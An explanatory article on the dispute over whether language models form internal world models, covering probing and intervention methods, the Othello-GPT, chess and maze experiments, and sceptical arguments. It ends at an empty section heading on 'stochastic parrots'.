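# The dispute over whether language models build internal world models

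## What is being disputed, and the tools used to study it

A large language model is a neural network that learns to continue text, and systems such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. In the first stage of training, the network predicts the next word across an enormous quantity of writing. It receives information about chessboards, cities and planets only through words. Since 2022, researchers have reported that networks trained this way hold, among their internal numbers, something like a record of what the words describe, such as which disc lies on which square of a game board, where a city is, or when an event took place. Such a record is usually called a world model. In the loosest sense, the term means an internal representation of the state of some domain, where the state is the facts at a given moment that determine what can happen next.

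Other researchers, sometimes working on the same networks, reply that the measuring tools produced these findings, that the text already contained the pattern, or that the supposed model is a collection of local rules that breaks when conditions change slightly. Much of the disagreement is about what a given measurement can establish.

### Predicting the next token

Language models work on tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the opening "To be or not to", a model computes a probability for every token in that vocabulary. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, write this as P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁), the probability of the next token given all the tokens before it. A training program then slightly adjusts the network's weights, the numbers on its connections, to raise the probability of the token that actually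 came next. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. If the model gave "be" a probability of 0.9, the penalty is about 0.1; at a probability of 0.01, it is 4.6. Chatbots are trained further on sample conversations and human ratings, but the dispute is mainly about what this prediction training produces.

Millière and Buckner warn against concluding that a network trained to predict tokens does nothing else. The training objective rewards correct predictions, however the network arrives at them.

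The dominant design is the transformer. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, so that the vector at "it" can pick up something from the noun that "it" refers to. A feed-forward part then transforms each position's vector separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its result to it:

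*vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + feed-forward output*

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the original token vector plus everything the layers below have added. It is hundreds of numbers wide in small models and can be tens of thousands wide in large ones.

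Activations, which include the residual stream, are the numbers a network computes while processing a particular input. After training, the weights are fixed, but the activations change with each input. So if a network keeps track of a game board, its record of the board must be in the activations. The residual stream is the natural place to look because later layers get all their input from it.

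No single number in the residual stream has to mean anything. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, without changing the model's behavior. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are weighted sums of many numbers. These directions would overlap and interfere if the model stored more features than the space has dimensions, which is called superposition. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), still classes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, because other causes could produce the same symptoms.

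### The question as it stood in 2022

Suppose a language model is given the text "Maria put the key in the drawer, then moved it to her coat. The key is now in her" and predicts "coat" as the next word. It may do this because "coat" was the last word to follow "her". Or it may hold a record of the key's location, which the second clause updated, and use that record to predict the word.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) pose the general question of whether networks memorise surface statistics, "a long list of correlations" with no causal account of how the sequence came about, or form internal representations of the process that produced it. Their experiment, on a network trained only on transcripts of the board game Othello, became the standard test case in the dispute.

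The two possibilities lead to much the same predictions on ordinary text. The predictions should differ on inputs unlike the training data (out of distribution), where the old correlations may no longer hold. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Melanie Mitchell recalls an image classifier for skin lesions that predates large language models. It did well on photographs like those it was trained on, but its designers noticed that it was more likely to label a lesion malignant when a ruler appeared in the picture, because rulers more often accompanied malignant lesions in the training photographs.

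Correct answers alone cannot show which kind of system one has. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) describes a program that predicts tic-tac-toe positions perfectly by looking up the sequence of moves in a stored table, yet it seems unhelpful to credit this program with a model of the game. Wrong answers are also inconclusive, since a network may have the relevant competence and fail for an unrelated reason. Some researchers still prefer tests of behaviour, but much of the evidence since 2022 comes from examining the inside of networks with two tools.

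### Probes: is the information there?

A probe is a small classifier or regression that a researcher trains to read a chosen fact from the activations of an already trained network. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared their probes to thermometers because one can place many of them at different points in a network and take readings without disturbing it. A linear probe can only multiply each activation by a weight, add up the results and compare the total with a threshold.

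In a toy network with two activations at some layer, we can ask whether those activations encode the grammatical number of the subject. The figures here are invented.

| Opening of the sentence | First number | Second number | First minus second | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dog | 1 | 2 | −1 | singular |
| The key to the cabinets | 3 | 5 | −2 | singular |
| The child | 6 | 7 | −1 | singular |
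| The dogs | 2 | 1 | +1 | plural |
| The keys to the cabinet | 5 | 3 | +2 | plural |
| The children | 7 | 6 | +1 | plural |

Neither number alone separates singular subjects from plural ones. The first number, for example, is 1, 3 and 6 for singular subjects and 2, 5 and 7 for plural ones, so the two groups overlap. But in every example, the first number is smaller than the second for singular subjects and larger for plural ones. If the pairs were plotted on a graph, the line where the two numbers are equal would separate the singular points from the plural ones. Training a linear probe means finding such a line. The probe is then tested on sentences that were not used to train it. If "The boxes by the door" gives 4 and 2, the probe correctly classifies the subject as plural.

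High accuracy on new sentences means that a weighted sum can extract the information. But Alain and Bengio found that in a network for recognising handwritten digits, the random layers of an untrained copy were enough to cut the probes' error from 8% to 2%. A probe's score on a trained network is therefore weak evidence of learning unless it beats the same probe's score on an untrained one.

Linear probes can also miss things. If a network represented singular subjects as (0, 0) and (1, 1) and plural ones as (0, 1) and (1, 0), no straight line would separate them, but a more flexible probe, such as a small neural network, could. However, a strong probe may compute or memorise the answer itself rather than read it from the network. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes a check by John Hewitt and Percy Liang, who trained probes on randomised labels. A probe can do well on those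 only by memorising, so the gap between its accuracy on real labels and on random ones roughly indicates how much the network itself contributes. The gap tended to be large for linear probes and small for nonlinear ones. Tiago Pimentel and colleagues argued that the most complex probe nonetheless gives the best estimate of how much information is present, which is reasonable if that is all one wants to know.

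A deeper problem, which no choice of probe removes, is that a network can contain information it doesn't use. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks of a pre-transformer design to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For one version, they used only sentence pairs in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. A probe still identified tense correctly 82.8% of the time in one such network, compared with 82.9% in a matching network trained on mixed tenses and 50% for guessing. Much of the tense information came from the ready-made word vectors that the networks started with. In a related experiment, starting with random vectors instead lowered the probe's accuracy from 82% to 61%.

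### Interventions: does the network use it?

An intervention edits activations in the middle of a run and then lets the run continue. In the toy network, "The keys to the cabinet" gives 5 and 3, and the network predicts "are". An intervention could swap the numbers to 3 and 5, which the probe classifies as singular, before the remaining layers run. If the prediction changes to "is", those layers were relying on the difference between the two numbers. If they respond only to the sum, which is 8 both before and after the swap, the prediction stays at "are". In that case, the probe achieved its perfect record using a difference that the later layers don't use.

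Millière and Buckner set two separate conditions for calling an activation pattern a representation. It must carry information about the thing it represents (the information condition, which a probe tests), and that information must guide what the network does next (the use condition, which requires an intervention to test). Kenneth Li's 2023 article in The Gradient, *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?*, illustrates both with a parable. A crow outside a window hears two people call out Othello moves and after a while starts calling legal moves of its own. The probe is like finding birdseed on the sill arranged to match the current board. The intervention is like rearranging the seeds and then hearing the crow call a move that is legal only in the new arrangement.

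Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) show in *Amnesic Probing* how far the two tests can diverge in a real language model. They studied BERT, an early transformer that fills in missing words from their context. They trained a linear probe for some property, deleted the directions it had found, and repeated this with new probes on what remained until no linear probe did appreciably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT still predicted words.

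A probe correctly identified whether a word began a phrase 85% of the time, against 59% for always giving the more common answer. Deleting that information raised BERT's word-prediction accuracy very slightly, from 94.0% to 94.2%. Deleting coarse parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) cut it from 94% to 62%, while deleting the same number of random directions cut it only to 90%. These accuracies are high because BERT could see the word it was predicting. With the word hidden, accuracy started at about 57%. Deleting phrase beginnings then lowered it by less than one point, while deleting parts of speech lowered it to 33%. Across the six properties Elazar and colleagues tested, probe accuracy did not indicate how important a property was to word prediction. They allow that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, so the finding applies only to the late point where they deleted the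 information. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) reproduced the experiment with somewhat different figures and the same overall result, then used methods that should delete the target more precisely.

Interventions also have weaknesses. Barez and colleagues note that an edit can change several features at once, or work through a pathway the researcher did not intend. Networks also store information redundantly, so an edit may have no effect only because it missed a second copy. Barez and colleagues advise treating a successful edit as evidence of causal influence, but not as an explanation of the mechanism.

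### An old term with several meanings

The idea of a world model is older than language models. In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that the mind builds "small-scale models" of reality and uses them to anticipate events. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg connect this idea to later work on animals, such as the 1971 discovery of place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that help a rat navigate. They also bring in control theory, where Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed in 1970 to have proved that the simplest regulator of a system must be a model of that system.

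Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI in which a program learns by acting and receiving rewards. In this field, a world model is a component, typically a neural network, that predicts the next state from the current state and a proposed action. A program can use it to compare the likely results of different actions before choosing one. Researchers often cite 2018 work by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber for this usage. Because designers build this component into the program, its existence is not in question.

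No one builds a world model into a language model, so the question is whether training produces one. Researchers also often look for something weaker, a record of the present state, without requiring the network to predict how an action would change that state. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg use this weaker sense, and they note that a network that counts as a world model in reinforcement learning need not contain one in their sense. Millière and Buckner require at least a representation that preserves the structure of its domain and that the network depends on to succeed. They also describe stricter definitions, which require the representation to be coherent across the whole domain or to support planning by simulating possible futures. The "world" may be the Earth or a board with 64 squares. Two people can agree on every experimental result and still disagree about whether a network has a world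 model because they define the term differently.

### Where researchers stood, and the positions since

A few months before the Othello experiment appeared, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, surveyed specialists in natural language processing, the field that studies how computers handle human language. They asked whether "some generative model trained only on text" could, given enough data and computing power, "understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". Of those who took a side, 51% agreed. Respondents also predicted how their colleagues would answer, and their average prediction, 49%, was close to the result. When the model could also learn from images or other non-text data, agreement rose to 67%.

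The results cover 327 people with at least two recent publications in the field, about 5% of those eligible. The near-even split depends heavily on who answered. In the United States 61% agreed, compared with 31% in Europe, and Americans made up 58% of respondents but only 35% of the membership of the field's main professional association. The organisers deliberately left "understand" undefined and told respondents to use whatever meaning they thought the community should adopt. The question also concerned what some future model could do, and understanding is a broader and vaguer idea than an internal record of a game board.

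Opinion on the narrower question has since settled into roughly three positions. One is that language models do have world models. Mitchell quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that a network that learns to predict the next word across many texts "is learning a world model", because text is a projection of the world.

Others hold that language models have no world models, or at least that nobody has shown they do. Mitchell cites the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati among those who attribute the models' success to approximate retrieval from memorised training data. The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning went further and said that a system trained only on language would never approximate human intelligence. One can also doubt the evidence for world models on the narrower ground that the published tests have not excluded simpler explanations.

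The remaining position is that researchers should replace the yes-or-no question with graded criteria for what sort of model is present, which domain it covers, and which questions it can be used to answer. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg want precise conditions that an experimenter can check one by one. They report having watched heated arguments on the subject in which they could not tell what the disagreement was.

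## The case that prediction produces world models

The most general argument for world models is about what good prediction requires. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the best-known version in March 2023, the day after GPT-4's release, in a conversation with Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. In the transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he calls text a projection of the world. He means that people write what they do because of things that happened and things they want and believe, and that the patterns in their writing are traces of these causes. A network can predict the easy words from the patterns alone, but having something that corresponds to the causes helps it predict the hard ones.

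Sutskever's example is a detective novel. On the last page, the detective begins a sentence that will end with the culprit's name. A reader who has worked out who committed the crime can predict that name much better than someone who only counts how often each name appears in the book. Sutskever concludes that the more accurately a network predicts text, the higher the fidelity of what it has learned about the world behind the text.

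The argument relies technically on the link between prediction and compression. A program that gives the next token a probability *p* can store that token in about −log₂ *p* bits, which is the usual training loss in a different unit. The total for a whole body of text is the size of the compressed file, so training a network to predict better also shortens the encoding. Sutskever thinks that a very short encoding has to exploit the process that produced the data. This is plausible because the rules of a process usually take far less space to state than its results.

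In *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever said that predicting the next token well means that you "understand the underlying reality that led to ...". He included people and their thoughts and feelings in that reality. He could also point to an early result from OpenAI. Before the transformer, the company trained a small network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews and found that one of its neurons tracked whether the review was favourable, though nobody had trained it to do that. A reviewer's opinion affects which words come next, so tracking it reduces the prediction error.

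The argument is strong for a perfect predictor, but real networks are not perfect predictors. It doesn't establish that training will find the short description rather than a large stock of partial regularities, or that any existing network predicts well enough to need the short description. It also leaves open which parts of the world a network would represent, since only those that affect the next word help prediction. The argument does have a testable implication. If a known process generates the text and a network predicts that text very well, the network's activations should encode the state of the process.

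### Chess as a first test

Board games suit this test because anyone can compute the true state exactly. Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on up to 200,000 chess games. The training data contained moves but no board positions. Each move was written as a starting square and an ending square, so a game might begin "e2e4 e7e5 g1f3".

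This notation let them test the network without a probe. Suppose the game so far is e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6, and the next token given is f1, where White has a bishop. The bishop can go to e2, d3, c4, b5 or a6. If the network predicts g1, it has apparently failed to track which type of piece is on f1, because bishops don't move sideways. If it predicts g2, it has apparently failed to track White's own pawn there. Toshniwal and colleagues used 1,000 positions from 51 to 100 moves into a game, none of them reached by a sequence in the training data. The predicted square was legal 74.0% of the time after training on 15,000 games, 92.9% after 50,000 and 97.7% after 200,000.

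To test whether the network could identify where a piece was, rather than where it might go, they added the moving piece's letter to a random 15% of moves during training. They then ended prompts with a piece's letter, such as N for knight, and checked whether the network named a square holding a piece of that type that could move. With the largest training set, it did so every time for the type of piece that moved next in the real game, and 99.6% of the time for other types. These figures are slightly weaker evidence than the others because the letters gave the network some direct information about the board.

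Two further results make the evidence less clear. The network was worse at listing all the legal squares for a piece than at naming one. When it had to give as many squares as there were legal ones, only about 85% of its choices were legal, even with the full training set. People don't play every legal move, so a network trained to imitate their games has little need to learn which other moves are legal. The network also did worse when it could look back at only the last 50 tokens. With 50,000 training games, its legal-move rate fell from 92.9% to 86.0%. Since a chess position contains nearly everything needed to find the next legal move, the network seems to have kept going back to the list of moves instead of relying on a stored board position.

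All of this evidence is behavioural, because Toshniwal and colleagues did not look for the board inside the network. The more recent *Chess-World-Model* (2026) trains networks directly to output the full position after every move. This is useful for comparing designs, but it can't show whether networks trained only to predict the next move would learn to track the position.

### Othello-GPT

Li, Hopkins and colleagues did look inside their model, and chose a simpler game, Othello. It is played on an 8×8 board with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Four discs start in the centre, and Black moves first. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour. The player then flips all the trapped discs. The game ends when neither player has a legal move, and whoever has more discs wins.

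The rules are short but awkward to apply from a list of moves. The transcript records where each disc was placed, but not its colour or which discs it turned over. Any square named in the transcript is occupied, but working out its colour requires the whole sequence, because moves made several squares away can change a disc's colour many times.

Li and colleagues gave each of the 60 playable squares its own token, with nothing to indicate which squares were neighbours. Their network, Othello-GPT, has eight layers, each with eight attention heads, and a residual stream 512 numbers wide. The researchers trained one copy on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 110,000 championship games. The random games matter more because they contain no strategy to imitate, so the network can learn only which moves are legal.

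On unseen games, the network trained on random play ranked an illegal move first 0.01% of the time. The rate was 5.17% for the network trained on championship games and 93.29% for an untrained network.

To test whether the good network had simply memorised its games, Li and colleagues removed every game that began with C5, one of Black's four possible opening moves. This took away a quarter of the game tree. They trained a new network on 20 million of the remaining games, and its error rate on sequences it had never seen was still only 0.02%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some of the same board positions may have come up in training by another route, but the network receives moves rather than positions, so a stored list of transcripts would not have helped it.

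They then trained 64 probes, one for each square, to classify the square as black, white or empty. A probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time. The table gives the error rates at four of the eight layers.

| Probe and network | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 7 | Layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, untrained network | 26.7% | 28.0% | 28.7% | 28.9% |
| Linear, trained on random games | 21.9% | 20.6% | 22.2% | 23.1% |
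| Nonlinear, untrained network | 25.5% | 25.8% | 26.2% | 26.4% |
| Nonlinear, trained on random games | 11.3% | 3.4% | 1.7% | 4.6% |

Even at the best layer, linear probes misread about one square in five, not much better than on an untrained network. A probe with one hidden layer did far better, and its errors fell steadily up to the network's seventh layer, as one would expect if successive layers were computing the state of the board. The same kind of probe did worse on the championship network, which also made more illegal moves, and its error rate there never fell below 9.4%.

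### Changing one disc

A board that can be read from the model might still play no part in choosing its moves, so Li and colleagues edited it. A one-move game, which is not one of their examples, illustrates the procedure. Black opens with E3, turning over the white disc on E4. Black now has D4, E3, E4 and E5, White has only D5, and White can legally play D3, F3 or F5. The edit changes E4 back to white.

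1. Run the network on the single token E3 up to the fourth layer. The probe for E4 reports black.
2. Work out from the rules what White could play if E4 were white. The answer is C4, D3, E2, E6 or F5. Three of these moves are new, and F3 has become illegal.
3. Adjust the activations until the probes report the new board. The formula is *x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x*, where *x* is the vector of activations, *L* measures how far the probes' report is from the desired board, and *α* sets the size of each step. Training a probe keeps the activations fixed and changes the probe. This procedure does the reverse.
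4. Run the next layer. It may restore the original disc, because it still has access to information from before the edit. Adjust the activations again, and repeat at every layer up to the eighth.
5. Take the network's five most probable moves and compare them with the five that are legal on the new board.

Each illegal move in the list and each legal move missing from it counts as one error. If an edit had no effect, F3 would stay near the top of the list and C4, E2 and E6 near the bottom.

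Li and colleagues did this for 1,000 boards that legal play could produce. The average was 0.12 errors per list, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone and scored the original predictions on the new board. Each wrong move in a list takes the place of a right one, so an imperfect list has at least two errors. An average of 0.12 therefore means at least 94% of the lists were perfect.

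They also did it for 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach. The example above is such a board, because a black disc arriving on E3 would have had to turn E4 over. The network averaged 0.06 errors on these boards, compared with 2.59 without the edit, so it did at least as well on impossible boards as on possible ones. This is the study's most impressive result, because no transcript leads to these positions, so a stored association between sequences of moves and next moves could not have supplied the answers. The later layers must have been working out legal moves from the contents of the squares, though they may have used either a general rule or many local ones.

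Repeating the edit on each square also showed which discs a prediction depended on. For the network trained on random games, these were almost exactly the discs that made the move legal, namely the trapped ones and the one at the far end of the line. For the championship network, many other discs mattered too, which fits its training on games between players who were trying to win.

### Was the probe doing the work?

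The study's weak point was its nonlinear probe. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Melanie Mitchell explains why the study did not impress her when she first read it. The researchers trained the probe, not Othello-GPT, to produce the board. If the activations were just a compressed copy of the move list, a powerful enough probe could recover the moves and calculate the board itself, so its success would not show that Othello-GPT had represented the board.

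Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, used randomised labels to measure how much probes can memorise. They gave every word in a vocabulary a random part of speech, and defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. On the language model ELMo, a linear probe identified real parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and random ones with 71.2%, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5. The hidden layer made the probe much better at memorising but barely improved its accuracy on the real task. On a second task, finding which word in a sentence another word depends on, a probe with one hidden layer did slightly better with random answers than with correct ones.

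Nonlinear probes can still be useful. Hewitt and Liang raised the selectivity of theirs from 4.5 to 16.6 by shrinking the hidden layer to ten units, with almost no loss of accuracy. But a high score from a nonlinear probe needs other evidence to support it.

Li and colleagues had two kinds of evidence against Mitchell's alternative, that the probe calculates the board from a stored list of moves. First, they tested the probe on an untrained network, whose activations also preserve some information about the moves. If the probe could calculate the board from any scrambled record of a game, it should have succeeded there, but it was wrong about 26% of the time. This makes Mitchell's alternative less likely but doesn't rule it out, because training might have left the move list in a form that is easier to use. Second, in the editing experiment, it is hard to see how adjusting a copy of the move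 list could yield the right moves for boards that no list of moves can reach. Still, the edits relied on the same nonlinear probe and took many small adjustments at five layers, so a sceptic could reasonably ask for something simpler.

### "Mine" and "yours"

Within a year, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found a simpler representation in the same trained network by changing the labels, as described in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. The new labels marked whether each square held a disc belonging to the player making the current move ("mine"), a disc belonging to the opponent ("yours") or nothing. The accuracy of linear probes rose from 75% with the old labels to 99.6% with the new ones.

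The reason is that Othello-GPT predicts moves for both sides in turn. Suppose one direction in the activations is positive when the disc on E4 is "mine" and negative when it is "yours". A black disc on E4 then gives a positive value on Black's moves and a negative one on White's, even though the disc hasn't changed. A linear probe for black discs would need to give that direction a positive weight on Black's moves and a negative weight on White's, but it has to use the same weight on every move. The nonlinear probe could recover the colour by combining whose move it was with whether the disc was "mine". Mitchell's suspicion was therefore partly right, because the nonlinear probe was probably doing some calculation of its own, but that calculation was trivial and the network had done the rest.

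Always guessing the most common state of a square at that stage of the game, without using the network, gives 61.8% accuracy. This is a fairer baseline than the roughly 35% that Nanda and colleagues report for a linear probe on an untrained network. The 99.6% accuracy of the probe on the trained network is still far above 61.8%.

Linear probes also made the edits much simpler. Each probe supplies a direction for "mine", "yours" and "empty", and to change a square one adds a multiple of the right direction to the residual stream:

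*x′ = x + α p*

where *p* is the direction and *α* its strength. Changing a disc's colour this way gave an average of 0.10 errors, about the same as the older method's 0.12. Nanda and colleagues could also erase a disc, which Li and colleagues had not tried. That gave 0.02 errors, compared with 0.11 for the older method and 2.73 for no edit.

They could also trace some of the steps. Attention heads in the first layer copy the names of the squares already played to later positions in the sequence. A linear probe distinguishes empty squares from occupied ones with 76.8% accuracy before those heads act and 98.9% just after. Some heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's, as expected if the network keeps track of "mine" and "yours". Another set of directions marks the discs that have just turned over. Subtracting one of these directions cut the average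 error from 1.69 to 0.49, so the later layers use that information as well.

From about the middle of the game onwards, however, the correct legal moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board. If the network always got its moves from its internal board, the board should be complete first. Nanda and colleagues suspect that the network uses a shortcut late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal, so it may need only a few facts about their surroundings. Yet edits to the internal board still worked in these positions, with 0.11 errors on average. Othello-GPT probably has an internal board and uses it, but also has other ways of finding a legal move.

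This work changed Mitchell's mind about the evidence. She writes that she was quite impressed by it, and more so after she and some collaborators tried to disprove its claims and failed. She doesn't describe the attempt, so readers can't judge how thorough it was, but a failed attempt by people who doubted the result is still some evidence for it. She accepts that the board information is causal and relevant to the task, but not that anyone has shown it to be abstract, or efficient to use in the way a person's mental picture of a board is.

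### Human games and mazes

The best results so far came from artificial games. The Othello network trained on human games represented the board much less accurately, which raised the possibility that world models appear only when researchers train a network on millions of random sequences. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that there had been too few human games. Far more human games of chess are on record, so Karvonen trained two networks on 16 million games from the website Lichess, about 120 times as many as in the larger collection of human Othello games. The networks read the games one character at a time.

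The larger, 16-layer network made legal moves 99.8% of the time and won 64% of its games against the chess program Stockfish at its weakest setting. In a sample of 100 games, every one had departed from the training data by the tenth turn, so the network wasn't replaying old games. Linear probes identified which of thirteen possible states each square was in with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for an untrained network.

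To test whether the network used this board, Karvonen deleted the piece that the network was about to move, by subtracting the probe's direction for that piece on that square. The text of the game was unchanged. If the deletion had no effect, the network would still move the missing piece, which is illegal on the new board. The share of its moves that were legal on that board was 40.5% without the edit and 92.0% with it. The effect was large but less clean than in Othello. In one example, deleting a pawn also made the network's other pawns less distinct.

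Karvonen also found a representation of player skill, which a network could not have learned from random games. A linear probe could tell players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% on an untrained network. The game transcripts did not include ratings, but weak and strong players make different moves, so estimating their skill helps with prediction. Adding a skill direction to the larger network's activations raised its win rate from 16.7% to 43.2% in games that began from 20 random moves. Karvonen suggests that the random opening had lowered the network's estimate of the players' skill, so it predicted poor moves. On normal boards, the same edit added less than three percentage points, while subtracting the direction cut the win rate from 69.6% to 11.9%. Of these findings, this one is closest to Sutskever's claim that a predictor of text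 will learn about the people who produced it.

Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023), in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, trained small transformers to write out the path through a maze given as text. They found that a linear probe could reconstruct the entire maze from the residual stream at a single token. Their interventions were less successful. Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, report that the earlier study could not isolate features that affected the output, and they set out to find some.

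Spies and colleagues studied two networks, nicknamed Stan and Terry, which solved 96.6% and 94.3% of mazes. The input lists the connections between neighbouring cells in random order, with a semicolon after each, followed by the start and the goal. In both networks, attention heads in the first layer copy information about the two cells of each connection to the semicolon that follows it. Spies and colleagues then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each residual-stream vector as a combination of a few features from a larger set, to try to undo superposition. Terry represented each connection with one feature, while Stan used two, one specific to the connection and one shared by all connections. Stan's use of two features may explain why edits along a single probe direction had failed in networks of that kind.

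The researchers could make Terry route its path through a connection that was not in the maze by switching on the feature for that connection. Switching features off worked less well. In Stan, switching them on succeeded in 35% of cases and switching them off never did, because the tests for switching off needed longer inputs than Stan could handle. Stan could not solve a maze with extra connections when the text listed them, but it could sometimes use an extra connection that the researchers added directly to its activations, so the limit was in how it read the maze rather than in how it used it.

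The maze results support Sutskever's argument less strongly than the game results do. The text states every connection in the maze, so the network has to organise and use the layout but doesn't have to infer it. The maze also stays the same as the path goes through it. In Othello, the input doesn't include the colours of the discs, and each move can change several of them.

### Reception and the standard of proof

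Othello-GPT quickly convinced some prominent people. Mitchell says Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, was impressed from the start. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain team, called the study "a compelling demonstration that LLMs build world models" in his letter *Does AI Understand the World?*. He had little doubt that models trained on human writing build them too. As further evidence, he noted that a model trained to follow instructions in English can also follow them in other languages, which he found very hard to explain without a world model. His conclusion about models trained on human writing goes well beyond what a network with a 60-word vocabulary can show. Li and colleagues were more careful and listed natural language as a question for future work.

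In these studies, researchers apply much the same standard before they speak of a world model. A probe, preferably a linear one, must be able to read the state from the activations, and it must do clearly better than it would on an untrained network. When researchers edit the state in the activations, the output must change to fit the new state. In an essay in The Gradient, Kenneth Li describes the result as a two-way mapping between activations and board, and does not claim that the network understands the game.

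This standard is stricter than accurate prediction or a successful probe. A table of memorised games would fail it, and so would information in the activations that the network doesn't use. But it has no agreed threshold for success. The edits gave nearly perfect lists of moves in Othello, 92% legal moves in chess and a 35% success rate in one of the maze networks, and the researchers counted all three as evidence of a world model. The standard also doesn't require the network to treat two different routes to the same state alike, which some later critics tested.

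## The case that world models are absent or unproven

Someone can accept all the data from the Othello experiments and still doubt that ChatGPT has a world model. People have at least four reasons for doubt, which are often conflated in public argument, though answering one may not answer the others. Some think text is the wrong material for learning about a world. Yann LeCun argues that predicting tokens is the wrong kind of computation. Subbarao Kambhampati thinks the models mostly recall their training data, and Melanie Mitchell points out that neural networks have often scored well for bad reasons.

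### The octopus on the cable

The argument from text predates the Othello work by two years. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define form as anything one can observe of language, such as marks on paper or sounds. Meaning is a relation between forms and something outside language:

*M ⊆ E × I*

*E* is the set of expressions, *I* is the set of communicative intents, and each pair (*e*, *i*) in *M* links an expression to an intent it can convey. For example, "Open the window!" is paired with the wish that somebody open an actual window. Understanding an expression means recovering *i* from *e*. A language model's training data contain only the expressions, so Bender and Koller conclude that the model cannot learn the pairing, however much text it is trained on.

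Bender and Koller's illustration became more famous than their definitions. Two people, A and B, are stuck on separate islands and type messages to each other over an undersea cable. An octopus that knows no English but is extremely good at spotting patterns taps the cable, and in time it learns to predict B's answers. Then it cuts the cable and replies in B's place. Small talk goes well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus answers "Cool idea, great job!", which B often said to similar messages, and A reads sense into it. Then a bear chases A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus can't help, because it has never connected the word "stick" with any object. Bender and Koller gave much the same question to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and it generated "You're not going to get away with this!"

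Current chatbots give better advice about bears, so the end of the story is out of date. But Bender and Koller had allowed that a system with enough text might score well without learning meaning, though they expected it to fail eventually because people keep having new things to say. Some translation systems learn from separate collections of text in two languages, with no paired sentences. Bender and Koller write that if these became as accurate as systems that learn from human translations, that would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they also suggest that such a result could mean accurate translation may not require understanding. If success can be explained this way, hardly any behaviour could refute their argument, which becomes largely a proposal about how to use the word "meaning".

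Sutskever calls text a projection of the world, and Bender and Koller call the messages on the cable a projection of the speakers' intents, but the two sides disagree about whether a learner can work back from the projection to its source. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, the philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) have no firm view on what the octopus represents, but they think a capable enough one could form hypotheses about whatever produces the messages, as scientists do about things too small to see. Their 2024 preprint offered no direct evidence that language models do this. The 2026 version adds an experiment by Shai and colleagues, who trained transformers on sequences generated by hidden processes. The geometry of the activations matched the estimates of an ideal observer who sees only the output and tracks how likely each hidden state is.

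Othello-GPT is a similar case, since the colours of the discs never appear in its input. So a network can recover the structure of a process from its projection, at least when the process is small and has strict rules. But as Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge, structure alone doesn't settle what a representation is about, because several different sets of things could stand in the same relations. Othello-GPT's record of the board would serve equally well for 64 lamps that switch one another on and off. This still supports Bender and Koller's argument about meaning in their sense, but it matters much less for whether a network tracks the state of a domain.

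Goldstein and Levinstein also answer the objection that a text-only system has no causal contact with the world. Cats cause people to write about cats, and this writing shapes the network, so a long causal chain connects the network to cats. A representation also need not be caused by the thing it represents. A barometer reading represents a coming storm because a fall in air pressure produces both.

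The argument from form now applies to fewer systems. Bender and Koller exempt models whose training includes more than form, such as photographs or texts labelled with how they relate to each other. Many chatbots take images, and their makers train them on people's ratings of their answers. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that winning the argument against text-only models may therefore achieve little.

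### Stochastic parrots

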